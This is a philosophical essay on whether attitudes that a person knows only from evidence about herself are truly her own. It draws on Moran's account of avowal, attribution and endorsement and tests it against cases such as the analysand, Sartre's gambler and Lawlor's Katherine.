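# Alienated Self-Knowledge and Whether Values Known Only from Evidence Are One's Own

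## Two ways of knowing one's own mind

In philosophy, self-knowledge is a person's knowledge of her own sensations, thoughts, beliefs and other mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, most philosophers since Descartes have held that it differs markedly from knowledge of the external world, including other people's thoughts, but they agree on little about what makes it different. Part of the subject concerns attitudes that a person learns about from evidence, much as a friend would, and cannot find by thinking about what they concern.

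Suppose Ruth says prestige means nothing to her, and her brother disagrees. He points out that she chose the duller of two jobs, which was at the more famous firm, that she mentions her university within minutes of meeting a stranger, and that she grew distant from an old friend the year he gave up surgery to keep bees. Ruth is honest, and she eventually concedes that she must care about prestige, because anyone who did these things would. Yet when she thinks about prestige itself, and about having a great deal of it, she finds no reason to care. Does she value it? And if she does, is it one of *her* values, in the way that her loyalty to her brother is? She could face the same question after a psychoanalyst's interpretation, or after an AI assistant inferred the value from a year of her messages.

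To get anywhere with this, it helps to know how people know their own minds when nothing has gone wrong.

### The ordinary difference

If a friend says she thinks there is beer in the fridge, it makes sense to ask why she thinks so, but asking how she knows that she thinks so would be almost pedantic. Edward Mark uses this example in the Blog of the APA's *Looking Without to See Within* (2025) to separate two assumptions people make about self-knowledge. The first, which philosophers call privileged access, is that her beliefs about her own mind are more likely to be knowledge than her beliefs about fridges or other minds. The second, called peculiar access, is that she often arrives at beliefs about her own mind by a method that nobody else can use on her in the same way.

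Richard Moran's (2004) summary of his book, *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, describes the ordinary case in similar terms. A person typically knows what she believes, intends or wants "immediately", meaning without appeal to her behaviour or any other observation. This independence of evidence seems to add to the authority of her word. That is odd because, as Moya (2006) observes in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, a lack of evidence counts against a claim in most other matters. We would discount the word of a witness who placed the accused in the kitchen but admitted that he had seen and heard nothing. Yet we accept Ruth's word on what she thinks of the new bus timetable, even though she hasn't observed herself to find out.

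Immediate knowledge can be mistaken, and it is not the only knowledge a person has of herself. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, calls it "not uncommon" for someone to ascribe an attitude to herself on the same sort of evidence she would use for another person. This is called *attribution*, and Ruth's concession to her brother is an example. *Avowal* is Moran's term for the other way, in which a person states her attitude by considering its object, so that the statement also commits her to the attitude.

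### One dog, two answers

Moran's own everyday example is the belief that the neighbours own a dog. Suppose a courier asks Ruth whether she thinks they do.

A woman asked whether she believes her neighbours have a dog would normally think about the neighbours. She has heard barking through the wall and seen a lead in their hall, and last week she saw the son throwing a ball for a spaniel. The spaniel might be his girlfriend's, but on balance she concludes that they have a dog. When she says "I think they have a dog," she answers a question about her own mind without examining it. This is an avowal. It also commits her to a view about the neighbours, so she will have to change her mind if the spaniel turns out to be a visitor.

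Ruth could instead answer as a stranger might who had only watched her. She crosses the road before her neighbours' gate, keeps her cat in when they are at home, and once warned a courier that he might be bitten. From this she could conclude that she presumably believes there is a dog next door. This attribution is reasonable, but after making it she can still wonder whether there is a dog.

Usually the two answers match. But say the dog died in the spring, Ruth knows it, and she goes on crossing the road and warning couriers. Now the evidence about Ruth points one way and the evidence about the neighbours points the other. To report both she would have to say something like "I believe they have a dog, and they don't." Philosophers know sentences of this form as Moore's paradox. The sentence is not a contradiction, since people do believe false things, and a courier could say the same of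 Ruth without any strain. In her own mouth it sounds broken. Moran treats it as a compressed example of two things coming apart that normally go together, ascribing a belief to oneself and endorsing it as true. (One might reply that Ruth has only kept the habits of someone who believed in the dog. Perhaps so. Then the attribution was false, and good evidence misled her.)

### From Evans's observation to Moran's condition

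The idea that people answer questions about their beliefs by looking at the world is usually associated with Gareth Evans. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he wrote that if someone asks him whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he must attend to the same outward phenomena as he would if asked whether there will be one. Andreotta and Winokur, in *Thinking Through Transparency*, trace the word "transparency" for this idea back to Roy Edgley in 1969. A question about one's mind is transparent to a question about the world if one can answer the first by answering the second.

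Moran's *Transparency Condition* turns the observation into a requirement that one answer "do I believe that P?" by considering whether P is true. An avowal is an answer that meets this requirement. The condition is puzzling because the first question is about Ruth and the second is about a spaniel, so it is unclear how facts about the house next door can tell Ruth anything about herself.

Moran answers that a person can learn whether she believes P by considering the reasons for P, if she is entitled to assume that her view of those reasons determines what she believes about P. Without this assumption, she would weigh the barking and the lead, conclude that there is a dog, and then need to inquire further to find out whether she believed it. The weighing would have no clear purpose. People ordinarily reason their way to conclusions without this extra step, so Moran takes the assumption to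 be basic to reasoning itself.

This rests on a distinction between two kinds of question that can be asked in the same words. Mark's example in the Blog of the APA is "What will I have for dinner?" Someone reading a menu answers by deciding, while a guest at a dinner party has to find out what the host is cooking. Moran calls the first kind of question deliberative and the second theoretical, and he applies the distinction to questions about one's own mind. A person takes the *deliberative stance* when she treats what she thinks or wants as a question to be settled by reasons, and the *theoretical stance* when she treats it as a question of fact about herself, to be settled by evidence.

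The deliberative stance does not let anyone believe things at will. When Moran opens his eyes in the kitchen, he cannot choose whether to believe that the items in front of him are there. But he would normally stop believing this if he learned that he was in an experiment and that what he seemed to see was unreal. This responsiveness to reasons is all the "activity" he claims. He also grants that people form most of their beliefs without deliberating. His claim is about what a person can do when the question of what she believes comes up.

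Not everyone accepts that this yields self-knowledge of the right kind. Moya argues that the account seems to run into circularity or a regress even for beliefs a person has reasoned her way to, and that it seems inadequate for other beliefs too. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, raises the sharper objection that considering whether P may produce a new belief, when the person wanted to learn about one she already had. If Ruth had never thought about the neighbours' pets before the courier asked, her answer accurately describes a belief she has just formed but is no guide to what she believed last month. Mark, who is sympathetic to transparency, concedes something close to this. He thinks the method can reveal beliefs as commitments but fails outright for beliefs as dispositions, meaning standing tendencies to act and react.

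This concession matters a good deal for Ruth and prestige, because her brother's evidence is all about her tendencies. On Moran's view, both routes lead to attributions of the same kinds of mental state, so they can lead to competing answers, and a person who gets competing answers has a problem. He therefore does not conclude, as the concession might suggest, that Ruth and her brother are talking about different things and have nothing to disagree about.

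### A norm that people can fail to meet

Logic does not require the two routes to agree. Moran insists on this in his 2004 replies to his critics, because Reginster had read him as holding that first-person self-knowledge "must" obey the Transparency Condition. Moran asks what sort of "must" this is. He points out that he introduced the condition together with situations in which it fails, where a person cannot reach her attitude by avowal or has to take some other stance towards it. She can still have knowledge of her attitude in such situations. Conforming to the condition is "an achievement of the person", and it rests on a capacity he calls partial, fragile and imperfect.

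A man with a phobia may conclude that the spider in the bath cannot hurt him and still be terrified. He cannot learn how frightened he is by thinking about spiders; he has to notice how he is behaving, for example that he is standing on a chair. Someone may also reach a conclusion by deliberating but suspect that she does not really believe it, and that her deliberation was a well-meaning story she told herself.

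The theoretical stance isn't always a way of dodging responsibility, either. Another critic, Jane Heal, describes a person who must decide whether to take on a burdensome task, and who reflects on his shame at an earlier failure in order to judge whether anyone should rely on him. He is treating his track record as evidence about himself, and Moran agrees that he may be acting quite responsibly.

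Moran suggests that transparency is an ideal even though people often fall short of it, roughly as avoiding contradiction is. People do hold contradictory beliefs. Yet a belief purports to represent the world, so a person who finds a contradiction among her beliefs cannot simply note it as a fact about herself. She has to do something, even if it is only to hold them with less confidence. If that is right, what Ruth has learned about herself gives her some reason to respond, though the norm leaves open whether she should give up the concern for prestige, look harder at prestige, or go back over her brother's evidence.

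### From beliefs to values

Ruth's trouble concerns what *Self-Knowledge for Humans* calls "substantial" self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of one's character, values and emotions. *Knowing Yourself* includes the complaint that philosophers of self-knowledge have had depressingly little to say about it.

Part of the difficulty is finding the right outward question. For "Do I believe that P?" it is obviously "Is P true?" David Finkelstein, whom Andreotta and Winokur quote, argued in 2003 that "Do I want X?" has no such counterpart. Several philosophers have since tried to extend the method to desires, intentions and wishes. The natural candidate for a desire is "Is X worth wanting?", but Moran gives reasons to be careful with it. He can acknowledge that a stick of gum or a trip to Geneva is worth wanting in some way without wanting either. A person can also want something *because* it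 is trivial and disgusting, be ashamed of wanting it, and still acknowledge the desire as her own. He thinks that pursuing a thing would not count as desiring it at all if nothing about it appealed to her or compelled her, even unconsciously.

This makes the test much looser than the one for belief. If Ruth thought prestige shallow but still felt drawn to it, she could avow the desire while disapproving of it. Her actual report is stranger, because she considers prestige and finds nothing in it to care about. It may still appeal to her unconsciously, and Moran's condition allows for that.

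### Three questions about Ruth

"Does Ruth really value prestige?" runs together three questions, and a yes to one of them does not bring a yes to the others.

Her brother's attribution may be false, even though she finds his case convincing. Perhaps she took the job for the pension, talks about her university when she is nervous, and cooled towards the beekeeper because he owed her money.

A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or protecting across many situations. Philosophers dispute whether having a value requires endorsement, which means taking the attitude to be justified by its object and standing behind it. Her brother could be right that something steers her towards famous firms and away from beekeepers, but it could be a habit or an old fear of her father's contempt rather than a value.

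Suppose Ruth does value prestige, even though she can see nothing worthwhile in it. Is the value her own in a sense that matters to other people? Her brother, for example, still has to decide whether it is a reason to buy her the watch with the famous name for her birthday.

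## Moran's analysand and what she lacks

Ruth's position resembles that of a patient in Moran's book. He calls her the analysand, the usual word for someone in psychoanalysis, and introduces her with a choice of troubles. She may be angry with a dead parent for having abandoned her, or she may feel that another child betrayed her or deprived her of something. Whichever it is, she found out about it in treatment, by collecting and interpreting evidence. (It would be natural to say that she resents the person. Moran brings in that word a page later, for a different patient, and eventually applies it to her too.)

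Moran says almost nothing about the other child, though he later refers to the child as "him". Suppose he is the analysand's cousin Tom, and that when she was nine he told her parents where she had hidden a bracelet she had taken from her aunt. Thirty years later she forgets Tom's wedding, dreams about him locking her out of houses, and changes the subject when anyone mentions him. Her analyst suggests that she feels betrayed by Tom. She goes over the evidence herself and finds it thoroughly convincing.

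Then she considers whether Tom betrayed her. He was six, her parents had asked him a direct question, and she had never told him that the bracelet was a secret, so she concludes that he didn't. (Moran also allows a version in which she can't settle the question.) She therefore cannot learn that she believes he betrayed her by thinking about whether he did, and the Transparency Condition fails. She will say "I believe that he betrayed me" as a finding about herself, but she won't say "He betrayed me."

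When she asks herself about Tom, her answer is no, but Moran argues in a footnote that this does not by itself refute her analyst's claim that she feels betrayed by him. Anyone who wants to withdraw the attribution on these grounds needs a reason to give decisive weight to what she avows. Her avowal is only one piece of the evidence that has accumulated in and out of treatment, which includes her forgetting the wedding.

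Her calm verdict on Tom is also some evidence that the analyst is wrong, and it might outweigh the analyst's evidence if the analyst had less of it. The footnote blocks the automatic inference from "she can't avow it" to "she doesn't have it", but it gives no positive reason to think that she has it. Moran stipulates that she does, as he may when describing a case.

Her attitude is harder to classify. Moran moves between her *feeling* of betrayal and her *belief* that Tom betrayed her, and these may not be the same. Perhaps she is like the man with the spider phobia, who is frightened but needn't hold two contradictory beliefs about the spider. Replying to his critics in 2004, Moran grants that his account of belief applies to desires, jealousies and periods of grief only with substantial modifications, but he still counts them as attitudes towards the world that have to make some sense in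 the light of it. A feeling of betrayal seems to belong in this group, because it involves taking Tom to have wronged her. Without that thought, it would be hard to say why the analyst should call it betrayal rather than dislike. So the patient has a problem on either reading, though a worse one if she believes that Tom betrayed her.

### Rey's educated neurotic

The patient with the resentment comes from the philosopher Georges Rey, who wrote in 1989 about self-deception and akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement). Rey's "educated neurotic" knows enough psychological theory and has enough experience of his own case to confidently ascribe a repressed attitude to himself.

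Suppose the educated neurotic resents his father and correctly believes that he does. His resentment is still repressed, because he can only ascribe it to himself on the evidence and can't consciously declare it. This is a problem for an account of what the analysand lacks on which an attitude is conscious if its owner correctly believes she has it, and unconscious if she has no such belief. Rey still calls the neurotic self-deceived. Moran is less sure, because deception seems to require a mistake, and prefers to say that the neurotic lacks ordinary first-person knowledge of his resentment.

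Rey explains such people by distinguishing "central" attitudes, which drive a person's conduct and explain it, from "avowed" attitudes, which she explicitly endorses. He compares this to the discovery that people had been using the word "jade" for two different stones. They could say that there are two kinds of jade, and he thinks we can likewise say that there are two kinds of belief. The analysand would then have a central belief that Tom betrayed her and an avowed belief that he didn't.

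Moran objects that Rey's distinction between central and avowed beliefs makes the conflict disappear. A collector can own one kind of jade and lack the other without contradiction. If central and avowed beliefs are as different as the two kinds of jade, the analysand can have one of each about Tom without any conflict between them. Yet Rey introduced the distinction to describe self-deception and akrasia, which are conflicts within a person if they exist at all.

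Rey could reply that the two beliefs still have contradictory contents, but I don't think this is enough. The analysand could believe that Tom didn't betray her while supposing, for the sake of argument, that he did, and there would be nothing wrong with her. Supposing and believing are different kinds of attitude, and contradictory contents produce a conflict only when she takes the same kind of attitude to both. Moran also points out that avowing something is itself behaviour. When the analysand tells her sister over dinner that Tom did nothing wrong, anyone explaining her conduct must take that into account along with the dreams, so the attitudes she avows can't be wholly separate from those that explain what she does.

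He concludes that "believe" means the same thing whether she is avowing a belief or attributing it to herself. Evidence can therefore count against an avowal, even though the avowal doesn't rest on it. He takes an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. Someone who says "I am going to bed at midnight" is announcing an intention, not predicting what she will do. But if a friend objects that she never keeps such resolutions, she can hardly answer, "True, I never do, but I'm going to bed at midnight."

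### As much access as anyone could want

If avowal and attribution can give a person knowledge of the same fact about herself, it is not obvious why it should matter which she uses, since she would know the fact either way.

Moran answers by improving the analysand's attributions until they can't get any better. He calls the result an "ideal symptomatic stance". She no longer has to work through the evidence, and her judgements about herself come as spontaneously as her judgements about the furniture. They are so certain that nobody else could challenge them, and they are complete, covering even her dreams, passing thoughts and associations, which only she can report. Finally, Moran removes the inference, so that she knows her own states as if by telepathy directed at herself.

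Ask her now about Tom and she will say at once, and correctly, that she feels betrayed by him. She will also say that he did nothing of the kind. Moran thinks she is still opaque to herself, and his argument can be put like this:

1. The analysand feels betrayed by Tom.
2. She knows that she does, but only from evidence.
3. Her access to the feeling could become spontaneous, certain and complete, and she might still be unable to speak for it.
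4. So what she lacks is something other than access.

Moran therefore divides first-person authority into two parts. *Immediacy* is a person's ability to say what she thinks without consulting evidence about herself. *Endorsement* means that when she says what her attitude is, she ordinarily also makes a claim about its object, and it is up to her to make up or change her mind about that object. The two usually go together, but at the end of the thought experiment the analysand has full immediacy and no endorsement.

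Wittgenstein noticed that we say "I hope you'll come" and not "I believe I hope you'll come." Moran imagines a host trying to improve the second invitation by adding that she is quite sure she hopes you'll come. This makes it no more welcoming, because the guest wasn't looking for more certainty about the host's mind.

Moran doesn't beg the question by stipulating that the analysand can't avow her feeling, because his argument only requires that she be possible. If authority over an attitude were nothing more than very good access to it, nobody could have that access and lack the authority.

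An analysand who took the symptomatic stance towards her whole mind at once would be impossible, as Moran argues in his next chapter. To treat her dreams as symptoms, she has to conclude something from them. If she treated that conclusion as another symptom, she would need a further conclusion about it, and so on, so at some point she must simply hold a conclusion. The argument requires her to take the stance towards only one attitude, so this does not undermine it.

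The claim that she knows of the feeling *only* from evidence may also contrast her too sharply with normal people. Corbí (2016), in *Self-Knowledge, Deliberation, and the Fruit of Satan*, argues that a certain sort of self-observation must play a central part in deliberation if a person is to recognise a belief or decision as genuinely her own. If he is right, people who can avow their attitudes observe themselves too. That would count against the view that self-observation is itself the defect. It would count less against Moran's conclusion that better observation would not supply what the analysand is missing.

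### What Tom has to do with it

Suppose a friend tells the analysand that her sense of betrayal is groundless, because Tom was six and did nothing wrong. In the reply Moran writes for her, she agrees entirely but doesn't see how this is relevant to what her attitude is. She says she surely does feel betrayed, since that is the only conclusion to draw from her thoughts, feelings and behaviour.

Her reply would be a good one if she were talking about somebody else. I can know that my neighbour's grudge is groundless and still be certain that he has it. But people who can avow their attitudes don't treat their own attitudes this way. For them, facts about Tom bear on whether he betrayed them, and *thereby* on whether they still feel betrayed. The analysand has lost this second connection. Moran says what she has learned about her feeling might as well concern some other person, or voices in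 her head. She can't restore the connection by making more and better attributions, because each would only give her another fact about herself.

Moran thinks this is bad for the attitude as well. If she can't find her sense of betrayal by thinking about Tom, that *suggests* it persists regardless of what she thinks about him. If so, it is a kind of fixation, cut off from how people ordinarily review and revise their attitudes.

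"Suggests" is the right word, because Moran himself provides some grounds for doubt. Colin McGinn's *The Character of Mind* (1982) argues that people must be aware of their beliefs in order to notice and remove inconsistencies. Moran replies that people mostly do this without paying attention. In his example, he believes that the ringer on his telephone is off, because he turned it off earlier. When the phone rings, he answers it, and his beliefs change without his having to think about the matter further. An attitude that the analysand can't avow could presumably change in the same way. She might hear that Tom had felt guilty about the bracelet for years, and find a month later that she no longer minded hearing his name.

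An attitude that someone can't avow may even be closer to the truth than the one she avows. In *Replies to Critics*, Moran (2007) considers the belief that one's brother is one's parents' favourite child. A person might show this belief in patterns of thought and feeling without ever having put it into words, and might sincerely avow the opposite. Moran allows that the avowed belief may be the one that needs correcting. So perhaps the analysand is being too generous to Tom, and he knew exactly what he was doing with the bracelet.

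I think Moran's positive claim holds, but only if it is stated carefully. Facts about Tom may well affect the analysand's feeling, and the feeling may fit those facts. But it doesn't depend on her own view of them, so she can't answer for it by giving that view.

The careful form also fits Moran's argument against McGinn. Automatic upkeep doesn't require awareness of one's beliefs, since the telephone belief changed without it, and deliberation requires more than awareness. Anyone who wanted to change the analysand's attitude would first need to know about it, just as someone rearranging furniture needs to see it. But people ordinarily change their minds by thinking about the subject of their opinion, here Tom, rather than by finding the opinion and moving it.

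She can still work on the feeling from outside. She might write Tom letters she never posts, or follow a routine the analyst recommends, and see whether the dreams stop. Moran finds nothing wrong with such methods and compares them to the aids people use when they can't rely on a decision to quit smoking. But while she waits to see what works, she can't say with first-person authority how she feels, because the answer depends on the results.

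Avowal alone would not make her well either. Freud contrasted merely intellectual acceptance of an interpretation with working it through, and Moran takes treatment to aim at an attitude the patient can avow. In his 2004 replies, however, Moran accepts a case that the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear put to him. Lear's Mr. A finds betrayal wherever he looks, and life is ambiguous enough that he can always find reasons for it. He could easily move from attributing an early betrayal to avowing it, and doing so would be part of his defence against treatment. Moran agrees that avowal is not sufficient for cure, truth, reason or freedom. If the analysand announced with complete conviction that Tom had betrayed her, she would be avowing her attitude, but she could still be wrong about Tom.

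### How deciding could be a way of knowing

Moran says that the analysand lacks authority, but people mean different things by the word. A city council has authority over parking charges because it sets them, while a motoring journalist may be an authority on them because he knows what they are in every city. O'Brien (2003) argues in *Moran on Agency and Self-knowledge* that even if a person's beliefs are up to her, Moran still has to explain why she *knows* what they are. Otherwise he has explained why self-knowledge matters but not shown that it is knowledge.

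O'Brien tries several ways of filling the gap on Moran's behalf. Perhaps the person knows that people normally believe what they conclude there is good reason to believe. This person could notice that she has reached such a conclusion and infer that she has the belief. But she might reach the conclusion and still not form the belief, out of what O'Brien calls "epistemic risk aversion". She would also need to know what she had concluded, and if we could explain how she knows that, we could probably explain her knowledge of her belief directly. Knowledge reached by this inference would also not be immediate.

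The version O'Brien thinks closest to Moran's view leaves out the inference. The conclusion of deliberation is itself a belief, and people who understand this can find out what they believe by working out whether P is true and, if it is, putting "I believe that" in front of it. She compares them to someone who knows how to calculate the length of the longest side of a right-angled triangle and puts "the length of the hypotenuse is" in front of the result.

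O'Brien likes much of Moran's account but worries that it demands too much understanding. She borrows Christopher Peacocke's example of a small child looking for his teddy. He thinks it is probably in the cupboard, where it usually goes. Then he remembers that Auntie is staying and keeps putting things in the wrong places, so he says, "I believe that teddy could be anywhere." He only partly grasps what a belief is and has no views about the nature of deliberation, yet he seems to know his own mind just as adults do. O'Brien prefers to say that people are *entitled* to ascribe such beliefs to themselves because they have a practical awareness of weighing options for reasons, which they needn't be able to put into words.

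In 2004, Moran addressed a closely related question from another critic, George Wilson. Wilson pointed out that someone who says "dinosaur" makes his mouth move in a particular way without knowing what the movements are, so making something true is not enough for knowing it. Moran agrees, and denies that deliberation produces self-awareness. Someone who wonders whether the neighbours own a dog usually forms a view about the neighbours without thinking about herself. Moran claims only that if she then asks what she believes, she is entitled to give that view as the answer, provided her reasons really do determine her belief.

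I think this answers Wilson but only partly answers O'Brien. Moran doesn't think deliberation produces self-knowledge as a by-product, so there is no mystery about how it could. But he says that the entitlement depends on the person's proceeding from an *understanding* that her view of the reasons settles what she believes, and I doubt that the child has this understanding. O'Brien's practical awareness looks like an addition Moran could accept.

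The proviso matters more for the analysand, because her view of the reasons doesn't determine whether she feels betrayed. If she thought about Tom, found him innocent and said, "So I don't feel betrayed by him," she would be wrong. She is right to distrust the method in this one matter, though it works perfectly well for her with dogs, and she can't recover her authority by insisting on using it.

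### The gambler who can only predict

Moran finds the same loss in decisions, using an example from Sartre's *Being and Nothingness*. A gambler has sincerely resolved to stop, and at the time his resolution seemed to him a real barrier between himself and the gaming tables. Now he is near them again, and he finds only the memory of an idea and of a feeling. For the resolution to help him, he has to make it again.

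The gambler has two ways of considering whether he will gamble tonight. He can think about his debts and what another loss would do to his family, and decide. Or he can look at his record. Seen that way, his resolution is a psychological fact about him with some force, and such facts have failed to stop him before. Moran thinks the gambler goes wrong by wanting to rely on the resolution as he would on a natural fact, or on a machine he has started that should now carry him along without further effort. But the resolution is only as strong as his hold on the reasons for it. If those reasons no longer seem enough, and so he looks for evidence that he will keep the resolution, he shows that he is unresolved, which makes the evidence worse.

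Other people can treat the gambler's resolution as a fact without weakening it. Moran quotes Hume on the prisoner who finds his gaoler's obstinacy as solid an obstacle as the walls, and reasonably chooses to work on the walls instead. The gambler's wife may likewise estimate how long his resolution will last.

Forecasting his own behavior well is not enough for the gambler, either. He might tell his wife that whether he will disappoint her again is an empirical question, that she knows the probabilities as well as he does, and that she should plan accordingly. All of this could be true, and she would still be right to think he was evading something. Forecasting can also make things worse. He reasons that he is bound to slip eventually, so he had better do it tonight, in a controlled way and with a fixed sum. Each such slip adds to the record and makes the next forecast gloomier and better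 supported, until he predicts his gambling accurately but doesn't carry out his decisions to stop.

In his 2007 replies, Moran says what this costs him. When the gambler declares "I'm not going", nobody believes him, and they are right, because it isn't true. He has lost the ability to know what he will do by deciding what to do. He may still know it from experience, and Moran grants that attribution can be better confirmed than avowal and a better predictor. But his family can know it in the same way, and perhaps better than he does. (Once he is at the table he knows perfectly well what he is doing, and may speak lyrically about its attractions.)

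The gambler's case closely parallels the analysand's. After he considers the reasons for staying away, it remains an open question whether he will go, just as it remains open whether she feels betrayed after she considers Tom's conduct. O'Brien's case brings out a difference, though. O'Brien intends, for excellent reasons, to go to sleep at the end of her chapter, and she knows that she intends this, but she reads on. The analysand's case has no such ordinary gap between intending and doing, because once she has made up her mind about Tom, she has nothing left to carry out. If the gambler is firmly resolved at six o'clock and weakens at nine, he is more like O'Brien. He resembles the analysand only if his resolution already no longer depends on his reasons, so that he can't find out whether he is resolved by thinking about them. Sartre's description fits that reading well enough, but not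 every weak-willed gambler will be like this.

### Lacking a say

Moran's argument gives no reason to deny that the feeling is the analysand's, though his remark that the news about it might as well concern another person could suggest otherwise. She is the one who forgot the wedding and has the dreams. His case against Rey also depends on the same person having the sense of betrayal and reaching the verdict that conflicts with it. If the sense of betrayal belonged to someone else, two people would disagree about Tom, and their disagreement would give neither of them a reason to see an analyst.

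Moran has shown that the analysand lacks authority over her feeling, in the sense that her judgement about Tom doesn't settle whether she has it. This leaves open whether she is responsible for such a feeling, and whether it could be hers in a stronger sense than merely occurring in her. Ruth may likewise lack authority over her interest in prestige, but that wouldn't make the interest her father's.

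## Whether the trouble is the evidence or the missing endorsement

The analysand differs from most people in two ways: she knows about her feeling of betrayal from evidence, and she doesn't endorse it. Moran thinks the second explains the first, but we can't tell from her case alone which one is the problem. For that, we need cases in which only one is present.

"Evidence" here means evidence about oneself, so the barking that tells Ruth about her neighbours' dog doesn't count.

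| | Known from evidence about oneself | Known without such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorsed** | Katherine works out from her daydreams that she wants a second child, and is glad to want one | Ruth thinks about the barking and says she believes there is a dog next door; Mr A thinks about his friends and says they have all betrayed him |
| **Not endorsed** | The analysand accepts that she feels betrayed by Tom; Cora learns from her own conduct that she is prejudiced | A daughter says "I'm furious with her" and thinks her mother did nothing wrong |

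If relying on evidence is what alienates people from their attitudes, everyone in the left-hand column should be alienated, but if the cause is the missing endorsement, it should be everyone in the bottom row.

### A daughter's fury

The daughter, like the analysand, doesn't endorse her attitude, but she doesn't rely on evidence to know she has it. Suppose her mother has sold the family piano. It belonged to her mother, who had twice offered it to her and needed the space. The daughter thinks her mother was entirely within her rights. Yet when she puts down the phone, she tells her husband, "I'm furious with her," without having inferred it from a sign such as her tight jaw.

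David Finkelstein's book *Expression and the Inner* (2003) offers an account of what the daughter is doing. People express anger by slamming doors and raising their voices, but they can also express it by saying that they are angry. The daughter's sentence both tells her husband that she is angry and expresses her anger. Finkelstein proposes that an attitude is conscious if the person can express it simply by ascribing it to herself. The analysand can't do this. When she says "I feel betrayed by him", she speaks the truth, but she only reports the feeling, as she might report her cholesterol level. She does express it in other ways, such as forgetting the wedding.

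In *Expression and the Unconscious*, Feyaerts and Vanheule (2017) develop a similar reading from Wittgenstein's remarks on how "I" and "she" differ in talk about the mind. They offer it as an alternative to "detectivist" explanations, on which people have authority about their own minds because they are good at detecting what is there. They also take "unconscious" adverbially, as describing how someone is angry rather than where the anger is.

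This view exposes a gap in Moran's argument. He showed that even with perfect access to her feeling, the analysand would still be missing something. That is a good argument against the view that she needs better access, but it doesn't show that the missing thing is endorsement. She also can't express the feeling by ascribing it to herself, and better access wouldn't help with that either. The daughter's case separates the two possibilities. She may be unreasonable, and her husband may tell her so, but it would be odd to say that the news of her anger might as well be about someone else.

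A defender of Moran could reply that the daughter does endorse her anger a little, perhaps because she thinks her mother should at least have rung first. People who say "I know it's unreasonable" often aren't fully convinced that it is. Many real cases are probably like this, but it is hard to believe that they all are.

A better reply starts from Moran's point that a person can acknowledge even a shameful desire as her own if something about its object appeals to her. Anger might work similarly. The sale *strikes* the daughter as a slight even though she judges that it wasn't one, much as a stick half in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. This seems right, but it concedes a lot, because she can't stop the sale from striking her that way by making up her mind about it. The anger is recognisably hers, but she lacks the kind of authority over it that Moran describes.

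*Attitude and Commitment* (Kloosterboer 2019) gives a reason to expect this of emotions generally. It criticises Moran's extension of transparency to emotions on the ground that an emotion also depends on what a person cares about. The daughter's brother might think the sale was shabby and feel nothing, because he never liked the piano. So a person's answer to "Was it infuriating?" can differ from whether they are angry. To learn about her anger by thinking about the sale, the daughter would also have to know how much the piano mattered to her, which she can't learn from the sale itself.

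Kloosterboer still sees a connection between having an attitude and being committed to the view of the world it contains, and she reserves the name "transparent self-knowledge" for the kind that respects this connection. By that standard the daughter has a problem, because her anger contains a view of her mother that she rejects. Still, she feels drawn to both views, whereas the analysand feels drawn to one and has only heard about the other.

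### Katherine works it out

In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) describes Katherine, who is standing by her son's crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head. They startle her, and she can't tell whether they are an instruction, a question or the answer to a question. In the following weeks, she puts away clothes that no longer fit her son and notices herself lingering over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy.

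Katherine infers from these promptings that she wants another child. Lawlor calls this *causal self-interpretation*, because Katherine is looking for the cause of what has been going through her mind. She asks "Why do I keep coming back to that?" rather than "What would make it rational for me to think about this?"

Katherine can't easily tell from her promptings whether she wants another child, because they could have more than one cause. She may notice that the child she imagines is always just like the one she has, and that she also fantasizes about freezing him at his present age. Perhaps she really wants to have *him* all over again. So she tests the first answer by telling herself "I think I want another", holding on to the baby clothes, and waiting to see whether the thought sticks.

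A feeling of ease would be encouraging but wouldn't prove much, since some people accept the first answer they find just to be rid of the question. Lawlor suggests two better signs, though neither is conclusive. The desire should explain why Katherine has been thinking so much about newborns. And once she has ascribed it to herself, she should begin to feel hope or anticipation, and to ask how they might manage this instead of whether she wants it.

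Suppose all this happens and Katherine is delighted. She has relied on evidence about herself throughout, but she shows no sign of being estranged from her desire. Quassim Cassam, who discusses her in *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, a draft chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, thinks the evidence may even bring her closer to the desire, because finding it in her emotions, dreams and fantasies could strengthen her sense that it expresses who she is.

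Lawlor thinks the case counts against Moran. She reads him as holding that ordinary knowledge of a desire requires endorsing it, and she objects that this confuses two questions, "What do I want?" and "What should I want?" Katherine can put aside the cost and the size of the flat and ask only whether she wants another child. She might find that she does and that having one would still be a mistake. Lawlor suspects that Moran was misled by starting from belief, which she calls "a very special attitude". The claim that people must see reasons for an attitude they ascribe to themselves is much more plausible for beliefs than for desires.

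Part of this criticism fails, because even if Katherine couldn't afford a second child, she would still see something good in having one, and Moran requires little more than that of a desire. But Lawlor is right that Katherine needed evidence to learn whether she wanted a second child, and using it did her no harm. She could have spent a month thinking about the merits of having one without finding out.

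Lawlor's argument doesn't automatically extend to the analysand, because Lawlor limits it to conscious desires, meaning those that nothing systematically prevents a person from noticing. Something presumably does prevent the analysand from noticing her sense of betrayal. We can still use Lawlor's two signs to compare the women. The analysand has the first, since her sense of betrayal explains the dreams and the missed wedding. She lacks the second, because after accepting her analyst's interpretation she feels no anger at Tom and goes on dreaming about locked houses. Unlike Katherine, whose inference led her to the desire itself, the analysand still has only an inference.

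### When evidence does harm

Moran doesn't think that treating one's own attitude as evidence is harmful in itself. In his replies, he accepts that someone can wholeheartedly endorse her compassion while reflecting with satisfaction on what it shows about her, though he finds this "unlovely". She risks keeping up the compassion for the sake of the satisfaction, which would make it depend less on the people she is supposed to feel it for.

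His example of real harm is a man he calls the rakehell, the narrator of Kingsley Amis's novel *That Uncertain Feeling*. The narrator comes home wiping another woman's lipstick off his mouth and feels ashamed. He reflects that a man who feels ashamed can't be all bad, so he begins to feel rather a good chap, and then he dislikes himself for that.

A friend of the rakehell could reasonably say "at least he's ashamed". Moran argues that the rakehell can't take the same comfort, because he is using his shame to help him decide whether he needs to go on feeling so ashamed. While he is deciding, his shame is no longer settled, and only settled shame would have counted in his favour.

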